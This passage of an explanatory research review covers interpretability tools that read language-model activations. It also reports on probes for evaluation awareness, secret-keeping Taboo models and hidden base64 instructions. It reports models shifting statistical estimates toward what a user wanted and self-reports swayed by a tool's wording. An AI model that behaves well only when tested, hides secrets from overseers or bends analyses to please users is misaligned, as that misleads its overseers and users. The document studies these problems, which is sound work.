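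Li and colleagues also compared LIT's answers from the shuffled target's activations with the original facts. This target had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz comes from France rather than Pakistan. LIT's answers matched the original countries 94% of the time and the countries the target had learned only 3% of the time, so LIT did not track what the target had learned.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the verbalizer's own associations between names and countries. But the target also began as an ordinary copy of Llama, so its activations for "Mohammad Aziz" may still carry an old association with Pakistan, and LIT may have been reading that. Under either explanation, a user who relied on LIT would have been wrong about what the target had learned.

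The fantasy version rules out lucky associations, and every method scored zero on all six attributes. The target had learned the fantasy facts reasonably well. It completed sentences such as one beginning with a person's name and "is from" with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.92, depending on the attribute, while a Llama that had not been trained on them scored zero. However, a fact stored in a model's weights need not appear in every activation. The target may retrieve Gravos Brixuna's country only when it needs the country to complete a sentence, and it doesn't need it for "My name is Gravos Brixuna". The verbalizers could not report the planted facts, but the zero scores don't establish whether the activations contained those facts.

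### Facts that the target never learned

In the last main experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the earlier setup by giving the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked. They created a larger fantasy set of 200 people, trained a verbalizer on the biographies of 160 of them, and used it to interpret activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on any of the biographies. A verbalizer that reported only what the target contained would have scored zero. LIT averaged 0.27, ranging from 0.12 to 0.45 across attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 0.37.

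These scores include some guessing, so they don't establish how often the verbalizer recalled a fact about a particular person. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, and a verbalizer that had learned them and picked one at random would be right at least 10% of the time. But the ordinary Llama had never encountered the invented countries and sports, so even a lucky guess had to come from the verbalizer. The experiment therefore shows that a verbalizer can attribute its own knowledge to the target.

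In a companion experiment, both models had learned fantasy facts. The target trained on all 200 people, and the researchers tested the verbalizer on the 40 whose biographies it had not seen. LIT averaged 24%, and a probe, the small classifier described earlier, averaged 25% on the same activations. Both are above 10%, but part of that margin could also come from guessing if some values were more common than others.

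Patchscopes' scores are especially hard to interpret because a single correct completion counts as a success. If it made 32 independent guesses among ten equally likely values, at least one would be right with probability 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Its real completions are not independent, and many name no value, so its scores are much lower. To estimate how much the rule helps, Li and colleagues returned to the shuffled set and prompted Llama 32 times without any activations, again counting any correct answer. Llama scored 0.19 on both favourite sport and board game. Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27 on these attributes, its only significant successes in the shuffled version. Llama therefore reached most of those scores without activations.

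The experiments also used models of 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers are more faithful. In nearly all the tests the answer is a short fact, whereas many verbalizers write open-ended descriptions, which are harder to score. The planted facts in PersonaQA don't quite meet the definition of privileged information that motivates the test, because a researcher could learn them by asking the target. PersonaQA tests whether a verbalizer uses the target's knowledge instead of its own, which is a weaker requirement than finding something that no prompt would reveal.

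### What activation oracles recover

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) responds to an earlier version of the PersonaQA experiments. Its oracles use LIT's basic approach but train on a wider range of tasks. Each oracle learned to read a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, and was then applied unchanged to fine-tuned copies of that model. The oracle could not have learned the planted facts in training, so a correct answer has to come from the activations or from a guess.

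The original PersonaQA data are not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled set of 100 people. They asked open questions about each person after giving the target only the person's name. On three openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but oracles with less varied training did about as well on that model, so more varied training doesn't explain the higher figure.

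An accuracy of 14% is low, but it is unclear how much better any method could have done. Karvonen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models answered open questions about the invented people with over 80% accuracy, but yes-or-no questions about the same facts with only about 55%. The activations may therefore not firmly represent the facts. Some correct answers may also be guesses, because popular sports and foods are as common after shuffling as before. A stricter baseline would be to ask the same oracle the same questions while it reads the original model, which never learned the facts.

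A more demanding test is whether the oracle can name a secret that a model has been trained to keep. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a secret word but must never say it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning texts. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

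In another test, the target followed a hidden instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier method of the same kind. This is weaker evidence of privileged information, because the instruction is in the prompt, encoded in base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), and a reader could in principle rebuild the prompt and decode it. Of the three secret-keeping tasks, this was also the only one where a method that just prompted the target did better than the oracle.

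The Taboo result is harder to dismiss, and later work on another type of verbalizer supports it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one unchanged verbalizer to three copies of the same base model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word. All three copies processed the same text, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. Text inversion or the verbalizer's own knowledge would have produced the same answer each time, so the difference had to come from the fine-tuned copies. Li and colleagues had recommended a similar comparison, using questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently on their own.

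A verbalizer can therefore report something about a target that is in neither the text nor the verbalizer's own training. But no single answer can be trusted, because at 21% accuracy about four in five are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess when confidence is low, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. Narrow fine-tuning on a single behaviour is also simpler, they caution, than the training of a commercial model, so other secrets may be harder to detect.

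Even an oracle that reads the activations may add little to what a researcher could learn by questioning the target model. In one informal test, Karvonen and colleagues asked a model for details about the film *Her*, and three of the 14 details in its answer were wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of those were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions about its claims worked about as well. One film is too small a sample for a general conclusion, but this is the right comparison for deciding whether to use an oracle.

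### Forecasting the result from the literature

A researcher can't always withhold the data from the model she is studying. When she gives it a story and then a questionnaire, for instance, the story is part of the experiment. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose another control, asking models that took no part in the experiment to predict its result.

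In a 2025 experiment, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it processed a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush, and fell partway back after a written relaxation exercise. They attributed the fall to the exercise. But GPT-4's training text includes questionnaires, clinical textbooks and first-person accounts, which suggest how a frightened person would answer. GPT-4 could have produced the same scores by continuing a familiar kind of text.

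In the proposed control, the forecasting model receives the text that the subject will receive and a description of the measurement. It predicts the score twice, once for a healthy adult who has read the text and once for a model. The prediction for a person ties the forecast to published writing about people. Schulz and Scheuber recommend using at least two forecasting models and several wordings of the request, and deciding in advance how close a forecast must be to count as a match.

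The forecasting models must come from a different developer than the subject. If a copy of the subject predicted the result correctly, the same weights might just be giving the same answer to a differently worded question, and if it predicted wrongly, that might be because models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. A model from another developer was trained on much of the same public literature but shares little else with the subject, so its predictions are easier to interpret whether they are right or wrong.

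Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, but not the score after each text. The models also said they did not know the study, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model may have learned a published result without being able to identify its source.

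A correct forecast means the experiment cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of familiar text, because both lead to the same scores. GPT-4 may still have had such a state, since a model that shared some process with anxious people would also be expected to answer as they do. The forecast doesn't make the original measurements wrong, but it removes a reason for preferring one explanation of them.

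A wrong forecast of a model's anxiety score does not prove that the model was anxious. The forecasts missed a fall in GPT-4's score after it processed a vacuum-cleaner manual, which the original researchers had used as a neutral text. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four newer or related models, that fall did not reappear. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than in any forecast, and this result persisted over repeated runs. They treat it as a reason to study what happens inside that model, not as evidence that it had been anxious.

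The method works only if the forecasting model can read whatever produced the change. When fine-tuning produced the change, Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a *told copy*, which is the model before fine-tuning with the training examples, or a description of them, in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the fine-tuned model, reading about the behaviour was enough to produce it. If it doesn't, and the copy has shown on another task that it can use such a description, fine-tuning may have added something more. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out extrapolation from training text.

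The same idea can be adapted to an interpreter. The builder at the lake could send her prompt and a description of the simulation, without the log, to models from other developers and ask them to predict the interpretation. If they all predict a norm of restraint, she should not count that phrase as a discovery about the run. It might still be true, especially if her description includes the agents' rules, from which a model could work out the outcome. If the interpreter reports that one agent began taking a double share in the sixth round, and none of the models predicted it, the report could be a real observation or an invention. She would have to check that round in the log to find out.

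## How the wording of a prompt changes the conclusion

Besides withholding the data, a builder can keep the data and change the framing. She learns most from a *factorial test*, which varies both the framing and the system. She writes several wordings of the prompt, picks several systems, and runs the interpreter on every combination, using the same data for a given system each time. She can then compare how much the interpretation changes with the system and how much it changes with the wording. The table of two prompts and two states of the lake was the smallest possible factorial test.

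A researcher needs to test every combination of wording and system because a wording may change the answer for one system and not for another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. She would miss it if she tried all her wordings on one system and then all her systems under one wording.

### A probe that followed the format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a two-by-two test of probes for *evaluation awareness*, a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers care about this ability because a model that behaved well only during tests would make the tests misleading. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish a model's activations on benchmark questions from those on ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions usually come in rigid formats, such as multiple choice, so a probe could succeed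 by detecting the format.

Devbunova varied purpose and format separately. She had another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions, and she used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark as casually worded test prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, based on activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

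| Probe's training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | User request, casual format | User request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe's classifications matched the format of the prompts almost perfectly. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark template, had almost no effect on them, so a researcher who varied only the tone would have thought the probe robust. The second probe's classifications matched the purpose of new prompts from the same four sources, but it may have learned to recognise the sources. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although those prompts are also tests.

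### One contrast in 36 wordings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a related way of measuring evaluation awareness, which needs no trained classifier:

1. The researcher writes one text that announces an evaluation and another that describes ordinary use, and attaches each to the same set of tasks.
2. She records the model's activations at one layer, averages them for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a *direction* in activation space.
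3. She takes new items labelled "testing" or "deployment" and measures how far along the direction the activation for each one lies. The AUROC is the probability that a random testing item lies further along than a random deployment item, so 0.5 is chance.
4. She repeats this at every layer and reports the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5. A score of 0 means no separation, and 0.5 means perfect separation.

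Researchers have treated this score as a property of the model and asked whether it grows with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues found that it does, while Manek reported that it falls as models get larger. Neither the method nor its published descriptions specify which texts to use in the first step.

Noël wrote six evaluation texts and six deployment texts, combined them into 36 pairs, and attached them all to identical tasks. His main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the scores for three pairs that differ only in the deployment text. In their shared evaluation text, an oversight team is monitoring a trial.

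| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first text would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the third would conclude the opposite. Of the 36 pairs, 21 had positive correlations and 15 had negative ones, and both published correlations fall within the range of these 36 values.

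A correlation over four models could easily be noise. Noël calculates that if every slope were random, there would still be a 0.83 probability of all six evaluation texts showing both signs, so the changes of sign alone don't establish that wording is responsible. For better evidence, he splits the test items into halves and computes each pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller samples, so each pair gives much the same slope on new items. He discloses that in a related check he changed the pass mark after seeing the result, which reversed his verdict, and that the conclusion now depends on the 0.874 alone.

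The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions computed from the same pair of texts on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

### Dividing up the variance

Consider only the smallest and largest models in the table, under the first and third texts. Averaged over the two texts, the models are nearly equal, at 0.206 and 0.203. But the larger model is 0.047 ahead under the first text and 0.054 behind under the third. This interaction accounts for about 84% of the variance among the four scores, the texts for 15%, and the models for less than 1%. (Noël picked these texts for their contrast, so the percentages are only an illustration.)

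*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, makes the same division for larger designs. Classical test theory puts all measurement error into a single term, whereas generalizability theory divides it by source, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. What the researcher wants to compare is the *object of measurement*, here the model. A *facet* is a condition of measurement that she could have chosen differently, here the wording and the sample of test items. Each score is a sum:

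score = overall mean + model + wording + items + (model × wording) + (model × items) + (wording × items) + remainder.

The variance of each term is a *variance component*. Researchers estimate the components by analysis of variance and, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes, set any negative estimate to zero. In Noël's main analysis, the model accounted for 0.8% of the total variance.

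A small model component doesn't by itself prevent a comparison. If a wording raised every model's score by the same amount, it would add variance but leave the ranking unchanged. The *generalizability coefficient*, Eρ², therefore counts as error only the terms that can change how the models compare:

Eρ² = *M* / (*M* + *W*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/*kn*).

*M* is the variance component for the model, *W* for model × wording, *I* for model × items, and *R* for the remainder. The researcher averages over *k* pairs of texts and *n* blocks of items. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of variance in the observed differences between models that comes from differences that would persist with other wordings and items. By convention, 0.80 is good enough for most uses. A stricter coefficient, Φ, also counts shifts that affect every model equally, which matter when reporting a model's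 level and not just its rank.

Researchers have used the method with one pair of texts and one sample of items. For that design, Noël obtained an Eρ² of 0.018 and a Φ of 0.014.

### Why more data doesn't repair the measurement

Testing more pairs of texts can raise the coefficient much further than testing more items. Noël's figures imply that *W* is about 46 times *M*, and *I* about 3.4 times *M*. With one pair of texts and unlimited items, the terms containing *n* disappear but *W* remains, so the coefficient can rise only to 1/(1 + 46), or 0.021. With unlimited pairs of texts and the four blocks of items that Noël used, it approaches 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.541. More items would show more precisely how each model responds to one wording, but another wording would still rank the models differently.

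Even with unlimited wordings, the coefficient would not reach 0.80 on these items, because the four models' scores hardly differ once they are averaged over wordings. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest. His own 36 pairs contain less information than 36 independent ones, because each text appears in six of them. The coefficient for the whole design is 0.257, but it would have been 0.629 in an analysis that ignored this overlap.

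Asking an interpreter the same question many times has the same limitation as adding items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated sampling with one prompt measures only the randomness of the sampling. In one of its simulations, a judge always gives the same answer the same score under the same instructions, but its scores change when the instructions are reworded. Repeating one prompt would make this judge look perfectly consistent. Similarly, a thousand runs of prompt A at the lake would give a precise estimate of how often an interpreter reports cooperation under that prompt, but wouldn't show whether a different wording would change the result.

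Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, compared the effects of adding repetitions and adding prompt formats in a study of what language models say they prefer. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations, in five formats with five repetitions each. He then measured how well the differences between models' rankings of the outcomes held up when the format changed, and found a coefficient of 0.348. He projected that doubling the repetitions would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516.

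About 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the format. Some of that would appear by chance, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format had no effect, and the figure averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. Hung did the study alone in a short research sprint, and he had to drop three of the eight models, including Claude, from this analysis because of missing scores. The formats also differ in more than wording. In one, the model chooses between two states of the world, and in another, it gives the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another, so some disagreement between them may be legitimate.

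Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and one modelled on document retrieval, and attributes little of the variance to the choice of prompt, even when its interactions with the language model are included. Because the effect of wording varies, anyone building an interpreter has to measure it for their own.

### A direction with no relevant content

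Noël also found that all his wordings share a weakness. The score is the best result over 24 to 36 layers, so even a meaningless direction will usually score above zero. A researcher can't interpret a score without knowing how high a meaningless direction would score.

Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to answer this question for trained probes. In a control task, the researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well as on the real labels, its accuracy says little about what the activations represent. Noël adapted the idea to directions that involve no training. Manek's direction is the average difference in activations between two versions of each of 204 questions, which differ only in the answer letter. Noël kept the differences but reversed a random selection of them:

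*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*).

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the activations for the two versions of question *i*, and *sᵢ* is +1 or −1 at random. The reversals remove any consistent difference between the versions and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

Noël compared this control with Manek's published scores for four models, placing the prompt either in the system instructions or in the user's message. The control scored between 70% and 116% of the published score, exceeding it in two of the eight cases. No model beat its control by two standard deviations with both placements.

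The test items explain much of this. The "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" items are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that responds to a prompt's format will therefore score well even if it has nothing to do with evaluation. Devbunova found the same confusion in trained probes. Such directions can also fail on other tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used several of them to predict when a model would output a particular marker. Four had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, about the level of guessing, although one of the four reached 0.931 on a single benchmark.

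Noël's coefficients come from four small open-weight models of one family, and estimates from so few models can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) obtained a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 from five models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Noël reports no interval for his 0.018. He repeated the analysis on two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The correlations again ran from clearly negative to almost +1, and the interaction between model and wording was again larger than the model component. But the model's share of the variance rose as high as 13.1%, so the 0.8% figure does not hold generally. Noël, the study's sole author, also wrote all the texts, and other researchers' texts might vary less.

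His results don't show that models lack a representation of being evaluated or that every published finding is wrong. Chaudhary and colleagues found a correlation with model size across 15 models, and it fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when he corrected for choosing the best layer. He could not apply the control direction to their data.

### Self-reports that followed a tool's description

Almost any text in a model's context can influence what it reports about its own state. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested this using a tool's description. He gave four models the impossible task of submitting data to a program that rejected every submission, for a different reason each time. With each action, a model also had to rate its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

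In the main condition, the models could also call a tool that did nothing except report that the system had returned to baseline. The models were told that this tool was recommended for "elevated processing strain" and would restore a neutral state. In the control condition, a different tool checked the system's status and reported that everything was running normally. Szeider ran each model ten times in each of five conditions, 200 runs in all, and none completed the task.

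After a model used the relief tool, its next strain rating was 1.17 points lower on average. The table shows the average change in each condition.

| Model | Relief tool | Status tool | Relief in description only | Relief in reply only | Relief tool, told to ignore the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.48 (16 uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 | never used it |
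| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −1.12 |

Szeider concludes that the description was the main cause, which fits the results for Grok 4 best. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reply alone had about the same effect as the description alone. His neutral versions were not entirely neutral, since the plain description still offered "a fresh start" and the plain reply still stated that the processing state had been reset.

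In the last condition, Szeider told the models that the tool's language was cosmetic and that their ratings should depend only on whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. One unusual run inflates Gemini's figure, but its average over individual uses was −1.71. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to support a conclusion. The instruction therefore failed in both models where he could test it properly.

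The models chose when to call the tools, so if they called the relief tool when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings might have fallen anyway. Szeider answers that they also chose when to call the status tool, and its effect was smaller in all four models. This weakens the objection, but Opus and Gemini used the status tool only 10 and 11 times, possibly when their ratings were lower. He could rule out this explanation by triggering the tools himself at random points.

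Even then, two explanations would remain. The reports may have been inaccurate, or the description may have changed the model's internal state, which the model then reported accurately, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. Only the first is possible with a separate interpreter, because rewording its prompt doesn't affect the target system. But when a model reports on itself, the wording can affect both the report and the state it describes, so researchers have to alter that state directly to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to the task, which was equally impossible before and after each call.

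### Estimates that followed a stated wish

Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment had a firmer standard of comparison because they had planted the true price effect in the data. Their neutral prompt differed by only a few words from the two that asked for a particular result. All the models could run code on the data. For each of two datasets, ten models answered each prompt 30 times and the four Gemini models answered each 15 times, giving 2,160 responses in total. GPT-5.2 extracted the estimates without being told which model or prompt had produced them, and its figures closely matched those of a research assistant who checked 46 responses.

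By the end of the simulated period, mergers had raised prices by 4.17% on average across all departments. The increase built up gradually, so sound methods that average over the whole period after the merger give about 2%. The most accurate models gave lower estimates when asked to show no rise and tended to give higher ones when asked to show a rise.

The wording also influenced how the models analysed the data. They generally used fixed effects, a standard way to account for lasting differences between hospitals, most often under the neutral prompt. Few analyses allowed for the gradual build-up, and those that did came mostly from the newest models when the user wanted to show a rise. That method is correct for these data and produces a larger estimate. A reader who checked only whether the method was defensible would find nothing wrong, even though the model may have chosen it because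 of what the user wanted.

The second dataset replaced hospitals with shops and prices with revenue, and multiplied the same underlying numbers by 100. It shows that the framing effect doesn't depend on a medical setting. But mergers had the same true percentage effect in every run, so the experiment measures how the models' estimates change with the framing, not how they change with the system. A third dataset in which mergers have no effect would show whether the estimates follow the data as well as the request.

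### Whether outputs should depend on prompts

A language model's output should depend on its prompt when the question or the definitions change, but Szeider's models had to answer the same question throughout. For Gemini and Grok, the effect remained even after an explicit instruction to disregard the tool's description. That instruction should have removed the effect if the models had lowered their ratings because they took the description as an implicit instruction to feel better.

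The objection is stronger against Noël. His evaluation texts include a monitored trial, a leaderboard and a certification, and the directions could differ because the model represents these situations differently. But then each score measures a specific contrast, such as the one between a monitored trial and a private chat, and scores from other texts measure other contrasts. Researchers could report each score with its texts, or average over many texts, but they could not present the score from one pair of texts as the model's general awareness of being tested.

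### When averaging over wordings helps

Suppose each wording adds an error *b* + *e* to the interpreter's answer, where *b* is the same for every wording and *e* varies around zero. Averaging over *k* independent wordings divides the variance of *e* by *k* but leaves *b* unchanged. Averaging therefore reduces the errors that differ between wordings, but it makes the answer look more certain without correcting any error they share.

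If the builder at the lake writes 20 prompts that all mention her hope for cooperation, their agreement is weak evidence about the fish. Prompts from one author can also share a less visible bias through repeated category names or examples. Hung compared five formats. Asking a model to choose between two outcomes and asking it to predict its own choice gave almost identical results, with a correlation of 0.99. But the choice format had a correlation of 0.01 with one format that asked how much the model would sacrifice to earn points, and −0.29 with another. A researcher who used only the first two formats would have seen near-perfect agreement. Only one of the 15 outcomes, whether a model would keep human oversight, reached the conventional threshold of 0.80 across all five formats, with a coefficient of 0.894.

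The builder can include prompts that lean in opposite directions, such as A and B. This removes a bias towards either answer, but it can't make an interpreter's reports depend more on what the system does. Averaged over both prompts, Interpreter 1 reports cooperation in 55% of stable runs and 50% of collapsing ones, the same 5-point difference as under each prompt separately.

Some biases don't come from the prompt. Noël graded all 36 pairs of texts on the same 400 items, whose format gives away the answer, so adding new texts would not remove that problem. In a seven-model analysis, subtracting the score of a meaningless direction from each result raised the reliability coefficient from 0.123 to 0.484. But on the main four models, two of the average scores were then below zero, so part of what was being measured reliably was how far a model's direction scored below a meaningless one.

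## Criteria built into an interpreter's training and grading

A builder can easily rewrite a prompt, but an interpreter may also have learned some of its framing in training, and a new prompt can't remove that. Whoever chooses the *objective*, the score that training is meant to improve, decides what counts as a good description before anyone uses the interpreter. Researchers have trained verbalizers to match answers that somebody wrote, to produce text from which a second model can rebuild the activation, and to predict what comes next from a short list of concepts.

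### Matching written answers

LatentQA is the question-answering task for which Pan and colleagues developed LIT. The builder gives the target model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and records its activations. She pairs them with questions about the target's behaviour and with answers from a language model that has read the instruction. Training raises the probability that the verbalizer gives to each token *aₜ* of the written answer by reducing

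−Σ log P(*aₜ* | activations, question, *a*₁ … *aₜ*₋₁).

Activation oracles learn from the same data and from two other sources. Karvonen and colleagues turned seven existing classification tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive in tone. They also trained the oracles to reproduce the words before or after the point in a text where an activation was recorded. No one has to write answers for this second task because they are already in the text.

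Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce one LatentQA example. A user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in the next response, the model agrees, and the user then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the written answer is that it presents such paradoxes, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The paradoxes follow from the instruction, but the answer-writer added the remark about curiosity, and nothing in the example establishes that the activation represents curiosity. Training rewards the verbalizer for reproducing both, so over thousands of examples it learns to describe activations in the answer-writer's categories.

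A false description can score well because the answer it is scored against comes from the instruction, not from the target's internal state. If the target ignores the instruction, training still rewards the verbalizer for reporting that the target follows it. The verbalizer may also make inferences that the target did not. For example, if a target has registered several clues that a user is Irish without combining them, a verbalizer trained to identify nationalities could combine them and report that the target believes the user is Irish.

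The question an interpreter is asked is another source of framing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on a single narrow dataset, simple rewordings of a question moved the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The narrow training data probably made both problems worse.

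### Rebuilding the activation

The verbalizer in the rhyme case is half of a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). It turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, turns *z* into an estimate *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly.

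The builder has to supply a starting point for this stage, even though nobody writes correct descriptions for it. Without a starting point, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which gave the verbalizer its style. They prompted Claude for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and suggested ten kinds, from unclosed parentheses to narrative momentum. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for departing too far from the warm-started verbalizer helped keep the text readable.

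The objective rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, true or not. Suppose the verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever a passage concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to treat his name as a sign of Korean court history and rebuild the activation well, even if the passage never mentions him. The description is then informative about the activation but false as an ordinary reader would understand it.

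Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changes one claim in a description and measures how much the reconstruction worsens, which shows whether the reconstruction depends on that claim. A separate check establishes whether the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld add that a description may retain a clause that characterises the activation but contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and a reader will take that clause as a finding.

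*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* formalizes the problem by considering someone who uses the reconstruction score to pick the right description of an activation from several candidates. With a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that has the best possible training score, this method can be right every time when the other candidates describe different activations, but arbitrarily close to guessing when they are false descriptions of the same activation. The paper shows that such cases exist, but not that they are typical. It also states a stronger claim, that almost every optimal NLA would fail, but marks it as probably false.

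The objective can also ignore true information, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Activations and estimates both have length 1, so the squared distance between *h* and an estimate *u* is 2 − 2*h*·*u*. If *μ* is the average of all activations that would receive the same description, the best estimate points along *μ*, and the expected loss is

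2 − 2‖*μ*‖.

The loss depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "it lies on the east–west line" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The loss is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for it.

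### How often the descriptions are false

To measure false statements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that could be checked against the text and judged whether each was true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the claims about themes were judged true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

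Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks apply only to claims about the input, not to claims about the model's thoughts.

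They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three smaller open models and found that the problem grew as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of claims. Some of these claims may still be true, since a correct statement about what the target was planning to write would lack support in the source. The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model reading only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

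Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters. They trained one NLA on Claude's ordinary guesses about what a model was thinking and another on guesses they told Claude to make false. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

| Guesses in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
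| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLAs finished with nearly the same reconstruction score, although almost everything the second one wrote was false. One reason may be that even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that last word, and it scored 0.67.

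Training removed some kinds of framing. When Zhang and Turner ended every guess with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions in fewer than 100 training steps. When they worked a love of Carthage into the guesses, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 0.6% within 200 steps. Both additions took up limited space in the description without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the usual training documents. Even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6.

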